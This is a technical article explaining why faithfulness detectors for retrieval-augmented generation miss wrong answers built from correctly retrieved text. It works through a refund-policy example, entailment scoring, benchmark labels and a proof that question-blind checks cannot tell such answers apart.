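# Why faithfulness detectors miss wrong answers built from correct source material

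## How answers from retrieved documents are produced and checked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a document collection. Search assistants and customer-support bots commonly work this way. The passages supply facts that the model never learned or learned wrongly, and they give the reader something to check the answer against. Many developers add a faithfulness detector, which automatically checks whether the passages support the answer. The obvious target is invented content, such as a price that appears nowhere in the passages. It is harder to catch a wrong answer built entirely from the passages, as when the model copies a real figure from the right page but the figure describes someone other than the subject of the question.

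### From question to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" and a method for fine-tuning a language model to use an external store of text as well as what it had memorised in training. Many later systems skip the fine-tuning and put the retrieved text into the prompt of an ordinary model. This also works with commercial models whose internals the developer cannot access, as Es, James and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ragas*.

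*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a current pipeline that the organisers offered to teams that did not want to build their own retrieval. TREC is a long-running evaluation of search systems under the US standards agency NIST. In the pipeline, a sliding window first cuts each document into segments. For every question, two search models each retrieve 1,000 segments, one by matching weighted words and the other by comparing numerical representations of meaning. A formula merges the two rankings, favouring segments ranked high in both, and a language model reorders the merged list and keeps the best 100. The generating model then receives the question with segments from the top of the list and writes an answer of at most 400 words, citing segments sentence by sentence.

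The context is the set of passages that reach the generating model, and it may contain very few. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave their models three passages per question and told them to answer strictly from those passages, or to reply that they were unable to answer if the information was missing.

A model given an instruction of that kind still generates its answer instead of copying it from the passages. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as drawing each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x, r), where x is the question, r the retrieved passages and y₍<t₎ the answer so far. The passages affect which tokens are likely, but nothing in the formula ensures that a number from the passages stays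 with the noun it belonged to.

Take an invented example, a company whose help page contains this passage:

> Standard customers have 30 days to request a refund. Business customers have 14 days. Annual subscribers have 60 days.

Suppose a user asks how long a Business customer has to request a refund, and the system retrieves a passage that gives the correct answer, 14 days. If the model replies "45 days", it has made up a number that isn't in the passage. If it replies "30 days", it is just as wrong, but that number does appear in the passage, in the sentence before the one with the correct answer. A Business customer who relies on either wrong reply and requests a refund on day 20 won't get one.

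### What an automatic check compares

The framework that Es and colleagues built, Ragas, shows a common form of the check. A language model first rewrites the answer as a set S of short statements. A separate prompt then gives the model the context and the statements and asks for a yes or no on each one. If V is the set of statements that received a yes, the faithfulness score is

F = |V| / |S|.

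With the policy passage as context, the answer "14 days" becomes a statement such as "Business customers have 14 days to request a refund" and should score 1. The answer "45 days" should score 0. A longer reply that lists the terms for all three kinds of customer and gets only the Business terms wrong should score 2/3, even though it answers the user's question incorrectly.

The result for "30 days" depends on how the model rewrites the answer as a statement. The rewriting prompt includes the question, so the model may produce "Business customers have 30 days", which the passage contradicts. It may also produce "The refund period is 30 days", which is much easier to defend as supported. The model then judges support without seeing the question, except for whatever the rewriting included in the statement.

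Es and colleagues found that their faithfulness score matched human annotators' preferences in 95% of comparisons between two answers. For each of 50 Wikipedia pages, ChatGPT wrote one answer with the page's introduction in its prompt and another with no page. The comparisons were easy in that no answer was deliberately written to put the page's own figures in the wrong place.

Human graders can work under the same restriction. TREC defines support as a function of an answer sentence and a document it cites, without the question as an input. Assessors grade support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). Precision is the average grade over all citations, and recall is the average over all sentences in the answer. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one sentence without a citation gets a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5.

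An answer sentence can be graded "full support" and still tell the asker nothing new. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, the query concerns the societal impact of sports and names athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence and the business side. One sentence with that grade says the impact is multi-faceted and lists the same four topics, which the cited document supports. The track's organisers also grade the relevance of the retrieved segments separately, and they measure completeness by extracting key pieces of information from relevant documents and counting how many of the essential ones the answer contains.

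### Faithfulness, correctness and relevance

An answer is faithful if the context supports what it states; some authors call this groundedness. It is correct if it is the right answer to the question asked. It is relevant if it addresses that question, whether or not it is right. Es and colleagues built the last distinction into their measure of answer relevance, which ignores factual accuracy. A language model reads the answer and generates n questions that it might be answering, and the score is the average similarity between these questions qᵢ and the user's question q:

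AR = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ).

The user's question is easy to infer from the answer "Business customers have 45 days to request a refund", so its relevance score should be close to 1, even though the answer is neither faithful nor correct. The answer "Annual subscribers have 60 days" is faithful because the passage fully supports it, but it is neither relevant nor correct for a user asking about Business customers.

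It is hard to construct an answer that is correct but neither faithful to the retrieved context nor relevant to the question. Suppose a user asks about refunds and retrieval fails, bringing up a page about delivery. The model answers from its training instead and mentions the 14-day refund policy in the middle of four paragraphs about the company's history. The answer is correct, but the context does not support it. It also scores poorly on the relevance measure of Es and colleagues, which penalises redundant material. In the ordinary sense of the word, though, it is still partly relevant, because a correct answer has to address the question.

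An answer can also be incorrect because the context is wrong. If the company changed the Business period to 21 days last month and the help page is out of date, "14 days" is faithful and relevant but incorrect. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey of the field, separates faithfulness from correctness because the context can be wrong. Comparing the answer with an outdated page cannot expose the mistake. The "30 days" error is different because the page contains the correct answer and the model misused it.

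Fadeeva and colleagues also write that a model may pick one of the entities mentioned in the passages, "producing a faithful but incorrect answer". They use the term factuality for whether established knowledge supports a single claim. Factuality is close to correctness but weaker. For example, the 60 days for annual subscribers are a fact about the invented company, but they are the wrong answer for a Business customer.

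They also labelled claims for both truth and faithfulness. Four small language models wrote long answers to 76 questions, each with three Wikipedia passages as context. About 90% of the claims in those answers were true, but only 35% to 45% were faithful to the passages, so for every model at least 44% of the claims were true but unsupported by the passages. Much of this gap comes from the prompt, which asked for equal numbers of details from the context and from the model's own knowledge, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show that a label for faithfulness cannot be used as a label for truth.

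### Entailment, claims and spans

Before a program can test for "support", the term needs a more exact definition, usually entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Language researchers use a looser standard than logicians, under which a text entails a statement if a typical reader of the text would conclude that the statement is most likely true. Entailment is directional. For example, the policy passage entails "Some customers have 60 days", but that sentence does not entail the passage.

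Natural language inference (NLI) models judge the relation. They commonly sort pairs of texts into three classes, which *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of detectors and the benchmarks used to score them, calls supported, contradicted and undetermined. Given the policy passage, "Business customers have 14 days" is supported, "Business customers have 30 days" is contradicted, and "Students have 45 days" is undetermined. The second answer contradicts the passage only if each kind of customer has exactly one deadline, which readers assume without noticing.

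A claim is a single checkable statement taken from an answer, and an atomic fact is a claim cut as small as possible. "Business customers have 14 days and annual subscribers have 60" contains two claims. A span is a continuous stretch of words in the context or the answer. The difference between claims and spans is important for source-built errors. "Business customers have" and "30 days" are both spans of the policy passage, but together they make a claim that the passage contradicts.

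A language model also splits the answer into claims. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o extract claims that a reader could understand without the rest of the answer, then used another prompt to find the words in the answer that expressed each claim. If the extractor drops the word "Business", the checker will test a different claim from the one in the answer.

### The conflict and baseless labels

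Much of the work on detectors uses RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 model-written texts in which human annotators marked the faulty spans. Niu and colleagues sorted the faults by their relation to the context. A conflict is content that the context contradicts. Baseless information is content that the context does not contain. Each label comes in an evident and a subtle grade:

| Label | In the source | In the model's text |
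|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted the 500 injured people |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars "disparaging" trademarks | The law bars "disqualified" ones |
| Evident baseless | A restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless | A customer praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

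The labels show whether an answer is faithful to its source, not whether it is true, so the restaurant may well deliver. Niu and colleagues counted added details as faults even when they might be true, reasoning that models often get detailed facts wrong and that RAG applications usually tell models not to add any. They also marked these cases "implicit true", and they made up 13.5% of all the faulty spans.

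The labels also don't record where the words of an error came from. In one RAGTruth example, a passage about ultrasound scans recommends weeks 20 to 32 for a 3D scan and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures", and the annotators marked an evident conflict. The model took the range from the passage but attached it to the wrong claim. In the refund case, an annotator would have reason to give the same label to "Business customers have 30 days", which uses a number from the passage, and "Business customers have 45 days", which uses a made-up one, since the passage contradicts both. A detector's score on conflicts therefore combines both kinds of error. An invented requirement to return the original packaging would instead be labeled baseless.

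### Reading an AUC

Most detectors score how suspect each item is and leave the user to choose the cutoff for flagging it. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well these scores rank the items, without setting a cutoff. It is the probability that a random faulty item is scored as more suspect than a random sound one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

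AUC depends on which errors the test set contains as well as on the detector. Suppose the correct answer is "14 days", and the wrong answers are "30 days", which is copied from the source, and "45 days", which is fabricated. A detector assigns a suspicion of 0.9 to "45 days" and 0.1 to the other two. It ranks the fabricated answer above the correct one but ties the copied answer with it, so its AUC is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If the test set instead has nine such fabricated answers for every copied one, the AUC rises to (9 + 0.5)/10 = 0.95, even though the detector still can't distinguish "30 days" from "14 days".

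A detector's measured performance also depends on what counts as faulty. Fadeeva and colleagues tested AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. It reached an AUC of 0.856 at separating unfaithful claims from faithful ones in long answers from a small Llama model. When they used it to pick out the same model's wrong answers on four sets of short factual questions, its AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.68. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the difference between faithfulness and correctness, but it shows that a high AUC for detecting unfaithful claims doesn't guarantee a high AUC for detecting wrong answers.

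### The families of detector

- Entailment models judge whether the context entails the answer.
- Novelty signals treat words, names or numbers absent from the context as signs of error.
- Context-reliance signals measure how much the model's output depended on the context, from probabilities, attention or internal activations.
- Claim-by-claim checkers split the answer into claims and test each one.
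- Language-model judges are language models prompted to decide whether an answer is supported or correct.

The categories overlap. Ragas splits answers into statements but also prompts a model for every verdict, and Belikova and Rykov class it as a judge. They mainly divide detectors by the access they require. Some need only the text of the context and the answer, while others need a model's probabilities or internal states, which a company that rents its model through an API often cannot get.

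## Kinds of wrong answer that can be built from true text

Take the refund passage again, which gives Standard customers 30 days, Business customers 14 and annual subscribers 60. A Business customer asks how long they have, and the model picks up the wrong number, 30. It can phrase its answer in three ways:

- "Business customers have 30 days."
- "Standard customers have 30 days."
- "30 days."

The passage contradicts "Business customers have 30 days", so a perfect entailment check would catch that answer. But the passage entails "Standard customers have 30 days", so even a perfect check would pass it, although it doesn't tell the customer their own deadline. A check might catch or pass the bare answer "30 days", depending on whether it interprets it together with the question.

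Because of this difference, a better detector could catch more answers like "Business customers have 30 days" using only the passage and the answer, but it would also need the question to catch "Standard customers have 30 days".

The gap is visible in the formula that Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give for faithfulness. For an answer a and a reference text R,

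y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise.

R ⊭ c means that R does not provide sufficient evidence for c, and a 1 marks the answer as faulty. The formula was written for the reference answers in question-answering datasets, but R can also be a retrieved passage. Neither this formula nor the one for factual correctness includes the question. The factual correctness formula marks an answer as faulty if R contradicts one of its claims or if a specific claim is untrue, so "Standard customers have 30 days" passes that test too. In practice, the annotators compared each answer with the reference answer to the question, which would probably expose the mistake.

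All three replies are wrong-span errors, because the model used the right passage but took its answer from a part that does not answer the question. "Wrong-span" describes where in the source the error occurred. The other terms below describe what the answer claims, so one answer can have two labels.

### Combinations that the source does not support

A recombination error joins parts that are each in the source into a claim that the source does not support. The simplest kind is the wrong-subject error. "Business customers have 30 days" applies a true fact about Standard customers to Business customers. In medicine, the same error could turn a trial result for one drug into evidence for another. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of model-written summaries, includes an example from sports news. In the original article, José Aldo is about to defend his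 title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. The summary calls the fight McGregor's eighth defence.

In a swap, two subjects each get the other's fact, so the answer makes a wrong-subject error twice. If the reverse is true, "Standard customers have 14 days and Business customers have 30" still contains every name and number of the correct answer. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, a test of questions about people and places that share a name, point out that one of their own scores can't detect a swap. For each entity, the score multiplies the share of its distinguishing name found in the answer by the share of its correct fact found there, so an answer that swapped two entities' facts would get full marks. However, they found no such swap in 600 outputs they inspected by hand.

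Merging, the error that Lee and colleagues mainly had in mind, is treating different entities with the same name as one. In one of their examples, the question is which state Judge Day was born in, and the documents describe three judges called Day, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. An answer that lists several of these states without telling the judges apart merges them. Lee and colleagues consider this the most problematic kind of incomplete answer because it can confuse or mislead the reader.

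As a refund example, suppose retrieval also returns a page from the company's equipment shop, which uses "Business customers" for a different group, who pay a 10% restocking fee. The model answers, "Business customers have 14 days to request a refund and pay a 10% restocking fee." Each half is true of one group, but the whole sentence is true of neither. A checker that splits the sentence into two claims will find support for each on a different page and miss the error.

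An answer can also put true statements in a false order or add a false connection between them. Suppose the help page has a note that the company introduced the 60-day term for annual subscribers in March and cut the Business period to 14 days in May. "The company cut the Business period and then introduced the 60-day term" reverses the order, so it contradicts the note. "The company cut the Business period to pay for the 60-day term" keeps the order but adds a motive that the note neither supports nor rules out.

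*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a false connection in a legal answer. The user asked what sentences two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward, had received. The system correctly gave Ward's four-year sentence, then added that Ruiz could appeal "this judgment" within 30 days, as though the defendants shared one case. It never mentioned Ruiz's five-year sentence.

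### True statements that still fail the user

"Standard customers have 30 days" is a true statement that answers a different question. Such a statement can come from the wrong passage, so this kind of wrong answer is broader than the wrong-span error. Leung and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for the facts of M. Harris's crimes. The system replied that a court had found Harris guilty of homicide and imposed life imprisonment. The reply was true, but it didn't say what Harris had done, which was to tamper with a business partner's brakes.

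An answer misleads by omission when the source entails every statement in it, but it leaves out something in the source that would change the reader's conclusion. Suppose the refund page also includes the sentence "The 14 days run from the date of the order," but the model's answer to the Business customer includes only the 14-day limit for requesting a refund. If delivery took ten days, a customer who counts from delivery will think they have 14 days left when they have four.

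Leaving out a whole statement can never make an answer less faithful in the strict sense, because a page that entails two statements together also entails each of them alone. But leaving out a condition inside a statement can make the claim broader than the one on the page. If the page gave Business customers 14 days "for unopened items", it would not entail "Business customers have 14 days", and a good entailment check could catch the error.

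### Fabrication, contradiction and outdated pages

As with the conflicts in RAGTruth, an answer can contradict the source whether its words are copied or invented. The table therefore separates where an answer's parts came from and whether the source entails it:

| Answer | Does the source contain its parts? | Does the source entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Business customers have 45 days" | Not the number | No, it contradicts it |
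| "You must return the original packaging" | No | No, it doesn't cover packaging |
| "Business customers have 30 days" | Yes | No, it contradicts it |
| "Standard customers have 30 days" | Yes | Yes |
| "Business customers have 14 days", from an outdated page | Yes | Yes |

Benchmark labels do not always separate invented details from true details that are wrongly connected. Ding and colleagues label a sentence "Fabricated" if the document neither implies nor contradicts it and outside knowledge does not support it either. In one of their examples, an article reports that five holes-in-one in a day of golf equalled a record from 2002. Camilo Villegas hit two of the five. A summary says that Villegas's two tied the record, and they label this as fabricated, even though Villegas, the two shots and the record are all in the article and the model only connected them wrongly.

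The last row is the outdated-page error, which no checker can detect from that page alone. If retrieval returns both the old page and its replacement, which gives 21 days, the context supports "14 days" in one place and contradicts it in another. A checker that looks only for the best-matching passage will accept "14 days". Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by removing documents that contradicted themselves.

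### Reading the question into a bare answer

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for answers like "30 days". In its example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "25 years old". The rule applies to the full statement that the reply expresses in the conversation, which is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Linguists call this statement the explicature. It must be understandable without the earlier conversation and have the same truth conditions as the reply had in context. The source supports the answer if a typical hearer would accept the explicature after the words "According to" and the name of the source.

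Under this rule, "30 days" means "Business customers have 30 days to request a refund", which the passage does not support. The rule does not change "Standard customers have 30 days", because that is already a complete statement. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave relevance to other measures.

They also had annotators decide whether they understood an answer before seeing the source. They found this order crucial for keeping annotators strict, since people tend to forgive an unclear answer when the source can fill in what is missing. With the refund passage in front of them, annotators might take "30 days" to mean "Standard customers have 30 days" and mark it as supported.

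Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, automated the step with a model that turns a question and its answer into a statement. One of their questions asks which naval base fell to the Normans. The passage describes Dyrrachium as an important naval base that fell to the Byzantines, and a question-answering model copied "Dyrrachium" from it as the answer. The passage doesn't support the full statement that Dyrrachium fell to the Normans, and their NLI model rejected it.

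A checker that reads the answer together with the question can also reject a correct answer. Another of their questions asks who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*. "Ted Danson" is right, but the passage says only that Danson plays Michael, who designed a heaven-like utopia. It does not identify Michael as the bad guy, so it does not entail that Danson plays the bad guy.

### Implied claims, inferences and incomplete answers

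A reply usually implies more than it states. A Business customer who is told that "Standard customers have 30 days" may conclude that the 30 days apply to them, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention it. If the implied claim counts as part of the answer, the passage no longer supports the answer. Rashkin and colleagues instruct annotators to apply the "according to" test strictly, without assumptions beyond what the text conveys, but also to reject an answer that misrepresents the source through misleading wording or missing context. The reply passes under the first instruction, but an annotator who thinks it misleading can reject it under the second.

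Implied order is even harder to check. "The company cut the Business period to 14 days. It introduced a 60-day term for annual subscribers" suggests a sequence without stating one. This can happen even when every sentence in a summary is copied from the source. The evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of faithfulness annotation, tells the judging model to mark a sentence as unfaithful when in doubt. But the model receives the source document and only one summary sentence at a time, so it cannot detect an order that two sentences suggest together.

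Researchers also differ on how much inference to allow. *Averaging Bias* accepts only what the source directly supports or trivially entails. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of models' step-by-step reasoning, also accepts valid deductions that combine facts from several passages. Rashkin and colleagues show that even a simple sum can be hard to judge. A source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and an answer gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions.

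Arithmetic from the refund page shows that by day 20 a Business customer has missed the deadline, but the company might make exceptions, so a refusal doesn't necessarily follow. I would not call an answer that predicts a refusal a recombination error if it lacks only an assumption that most readers would make, but a strict annotator could still mark it as unsupported.

An ambiguous question can have no single right span. For example, the Business customer might also have an annual subscription. The passage gives 14 days for one and 60 for the other, but doesn't explain which applies to someone with both. Neither number is clearly a wrong-span error, and the best answer gives both and explains the conflict. Lee and colleagues similarly call an answer complete only if it gives every valid answer with the entity it belongs to. In their scheme, "Alabama" is an "ambiguous" answer to the question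 about Judge Day, though they note that it can still be useful if the asker most likely meant that judge. Even with worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 gave complete answers to only 58% of their questions.

A partial answer is visibly incomplete. Someone who asks about both Standard and Business customers but learns only the Business deadline knows that the answer for Standard customers is missing. Omitting the start date of the 14-day period is more dangerous, because nothing in the answer suggests that anything was left out.

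### Where annotators disagree

Ding and colleagues tried to give the uncertain cases labels of their own. Two graduate students annotated 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries. Besides the supported and unsupported classes, they could label a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document D did not entail it alone but did so together with outside knowledge E:

D ⊭ s and E ∪ D ⊨ s.

In one example, an article reports that in 1963 Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he collected his sixth in 1986. A summary of the article says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would say the article supports this, but someone who doesn't know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket would not.

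About 76% of the sentences were faithful and 14% were unfaithful. Another 8% were "Out-Dependent", meaning that the label depended on how much outside knowledge the annotator allowed. Fewer than 1% were "Ambiguous", meaning that different readings led to different labels.

The Ambiguous class is small, but it can include errors built from source text. In one article, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and Russia maintains that the jet was in Syrian airspace. In a summary of the article, Turkey claims that the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. The annotators of FaithBench, an earlier benchmark, all marked this as an error. Ding and colleagues recorded it as either contradicted or explicitly supported, depending on the reading.

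Detectors miss many unfaithful sentences even when the labels are clear. When Ding and colleagues removed the sentences with uncertain labels, GPT-5 still caught only 58% of the unfaithful ones and DeepSeek-R1 caught 64%. MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for this kind of check, caught 28%. The study used summaries with no user question, so it has no examples of a true statement that answers the wrong question.

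Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 existing benchmarks. They used language models to pick out 344 items whose human labels looked doubtful, and pairs of annotators then checked them. The pairs agreed on only 52.4% in the first round, but because the items were chosen for their doubtful labels, this rate doesn't show how often people disagree in general. In the end, 159 items (9.1% of the full set) were ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label. The main cause of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the document in 37.7% of the ambiguous cases, unclear language in 29.6%, missing background knowledge in 20.1% and numerical precision in 10.1%.

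Before this check, Seo and colleagues had removed about 3% of their original examples because the statements closely matched text in the document and were therefore too easy to verify. That makes sense when testing whether a document supports a statement. But "Standard customers have 30 days" also closely matches its source, and it is easy to verify only because the test doesn't include the question.

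### What published taxonomies call these errors

Pham and colleagues come closest to naming the wrong-subject error. They had a language model criticise reasoning steps in its own words, grouped more than 30,000 of these criticisms by similarity, and merged the groups by hand into eight categories. One of them, "Confusion", covers steps that attach information from the context to the wrong entity, swap attributes or reverse a relationship. "Contradiction" and "Groundedness Violation", which covers unsupported claims, are separate categories. The categories can overlap, since "Business customers have 30 days" fits both Confusion and Contradiction. Annotators agreed more on whether a step was faithful (κ = 0.82) than on the type of error (κ = 0.75), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance.

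*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 types of error. It mentions confusion between people, periods or events, but only as a mistake about the world. The same confusion about a supplied document has no type of its own and would usually count as a contradiction of the input. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses five broad types. One of them, "context inconsistency", covers everything that the context contradicts or fails to support.

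| Taxonomy | Wrong subject | True statement, wrong question | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Conflict or baseless | None | None |
| Ding and colleagues | Contradicting or Fabricated | None | None |
| Pham and colleagues | Confusion | None | Rule Violation, if a step overlooks an exception |
| Leung and colleagues | Misinterpretation | Contextual Misalignment | Incomplete Answer |
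| Xu and colleagues | Contradiction with Input Content | Task Requirement Inconsistency, at most | Information Omission |
| Liu and colleagues | Context inconsistency | Instruction inconsistency, at most | None |

Only Leung and colleagues have a category specifically for true statements that miss the question. They were classifying everything that goes wrong in a RAG system, so they started from incorrect answers and worked back to the cause. Most of the other taxonomies start from the relation between a text and its source, and these answers have no fault in that relation.

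The "Misinterpretation" category is very broad, covering any answer that misuses or misrepresents the retrieved text, whether it merges two court cases or misreads a sentence. An automatic classifier assigned 178 of 832 wrong answers to it, compared with 34 to fabricated content and 14 to Contextual Misalignment. These counts are rough, because the classifier's error types matched the human labels only 40.3% of the time.

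## Entailment checks and the missing question

An entailment detector uses an NLI model to decide whether the context supports the answer. Most NLI models were trained on pairs of single sentences, but a retrieved context can be several pages long and an answer several paragraphs. The detector therefore splits both into pieces, scores the pieces against each other and combines the scores into one number.

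### From sentence pairs to a single score

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) showed why it matters to split texts into sentences before checking entailment. They tested an NLI model on a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the document. Given both texts whole, the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When they compared the texts one sentence pair at a time, the last summary sentence never scored above 0.04.

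The simpler of their two detectors works in four steps:

1. Split the context into M pieces and the answer into N pieces.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair. This gives Eᵢⱼ, the probability that context piece i entails answer piece j.
3. For each answer piece, keep only the highest of its M scores.
4. Average the N scores that remain.

As a formula,

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ.

In their example, the scores were:

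| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The bottom row averages 0.67. Without the faulty sentence it would average 0.985, so the fault lowers the score, but the summary would still pass a cutoff of 0.5. In a ten-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence and nine well-supported ones, the average would be about 0.9.

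A maximum depends on a single score, which may be high by chance. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that replaces the maximum with a small trained layer, which uses the distribution of all the scores for a summary sentence. This version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%.

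AlignScore uses the same method with larger pieces of context. It splits the context into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, takes each sentence's highest score across the chunks, and averages those scores (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). Its underlying model learned from 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task, one of which is NLI.

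*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a detector that judges each sentence c of the answer separately. It accepts the sentence if at least one document D supports it:

maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c) > 0.5.

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) comes from Vectara, which sells a RAG platform. HHEM takes the whole answer and returns one score between 0 and 1.

None of these four detectors receives the user's question:

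| Detector | Inputs | How it reaches a score |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Document, summary | Best document sentence for each summary sentence, then the average |
| AlignScore | Context, claim | Best chunk for each sentence, then the average |
| MiniCheck | Document, claim | Best document for each sentence |
| HHEM | Source texts, generated text | One score for the whole text |

Vectara's current documentation for HHEM, *Quality and Evaluation*, lists the fields that a developer can send: the generated text, the source texts and an optional choice of model. There is no field for a question, although Vectara recommends the service for checking answers as well as summaries. SummaC was built for summaries, which usually don't respond to a question, and later detectors kept the same two inputs, the source and the generated text, when developers began to use them on answers. *Token-Level Truth*,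 from vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, describes a detector that does take the question, along with the context and the answer.

### Two questions, one score

Suppose a detector computes a score f(C, a) from the context C and the answer a, and accepts the answer if the score is above a threshold. Let C be the refund passage and a be "30 days". A Standard customer and a Business customer each ask how long they have to request a refund, and both get this answer. It is right for the Standard customer and wrong for the Business customer, but f(C, a) is the same both times.

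| | Standard customer asks | Business customer asks |
|---|---|---|
| f(C, a) > t | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer |
| f(C, a) ≤ t | Rejects a right answer | Rejects a wrong answer |

Whichever row applies, the detector gets exactly one of the two verdicts right. Moving the threshold can only change which customer gets the wrong verdict. A better NLI model doesn't help, because the argument holds for any f with the same inputs. Randomizing the verdict doesn't help either, since a detector that accepts "30 days" with probability p still gets p + (1 − p) = 1 verdict right on average.

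By the same reasoning, the AUC is exactly 0.5 if each of n answers appears twice in the test set with the same context, once under a question that it answers correctly and once under a question that it doesn't. The sound items and the faulty items then have the same list of scores, s₁ to sₙ. The AUC compares every faulty item with every sound one. If sᵢ marks an answer as more suspect than sⱼ does, the detector ranks faulty item i correctly against sound item j but ranks faulty item j incorrectly against sound item i, so the two comparisons average one half. Ties also count one half. The result is the same however well the detector judges entailment.

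The same proof applies to "Standard customers have 30 days." It gets the same score for both customers, although it is a good answer for only one of them.

The proof requires both the context and the answer to stay the same when the question changes, and in practice they often don't. If the company had separate pages for Standard and Business customers, a search for the Business terms might return only the Business page, which doesn't contain "30 days". The context would then carry information about the question. The answer can also carry this information. A model that replies "Business customers have 30 days" has copied the subject of the question into its answer, and a detector can test that claim against the passage. When a short answer comes from a passage that covers several subjects, neither the passage nor the answer shows which subject the question was about.

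A bare "30 days" is also an unusual input for an NLI model. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *PrefixNLI* that entailment was defined for complete sentences and that NLI models were trained on them. They tested MiniCheck on summary sentences cut off partway. Its F1 score for finding the unfaithful ones, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 72.9% on one test set and 33.3% on another. A similar-sized model they trained on cut-off sentences scored 78.1% and 47.6%. Short answers differ from cut-off sentences, but the result suggests that NLI scores are less dependable for fragments than for full sentences.

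The simplest way to supply the question is to add it to the context. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) gave HHEM the context followed by the question as its premise, and the answer as the statement to check. He found that this worked better than using the context alone. The proof no longer applies, because the score can now change with the question. A model might use the question to work out what "30 days" refers to.

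But in strict logic, adding text to a premise never cancels an entailment. If the refund passage entails "Standard customers have 30 days", then so does the refund passage followed by a question about Business customers. An ideal entailment model would accept that answer however the developer arranged the premise. Sardana found HHEM of little use on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or comparing facts in a passage, even when the question was added. A wrong answer to such a question can easily be a real name or number that the passage gives for something else.

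### Turning question and answer into one statement

A more thorough fix is to convert the question q and the answer a into a single statement s(q, a) and score that against the context. "30 days" then becomes a claim about Standard customers in one case and about Business customers in the other. The inputs now differ, so the two cases can get different scores.

Chen and colleagues, whose NLI model rejected the Dyrrachium answer, tested this idea in 2021 with a chain of four models. The first, a question-answering model, copied an answer from a passage. The second turned the question and answer into a statement. The third rewrote the passage sentence that contained the answer so that it made sense alone, for example by replacing "the series" with the name of the series. The fourth, an NLI model, judged whether the rewritten sentence entailed the statement.

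They first used SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in their passage. The question-answering model still answered these questions with a span of the passage. The NLI model had never trained on this dataset, but it rejected 78.5% of those answers and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to the other questions. It therefore accepted about one in five of the answers that came from the passage but couldn't be right.

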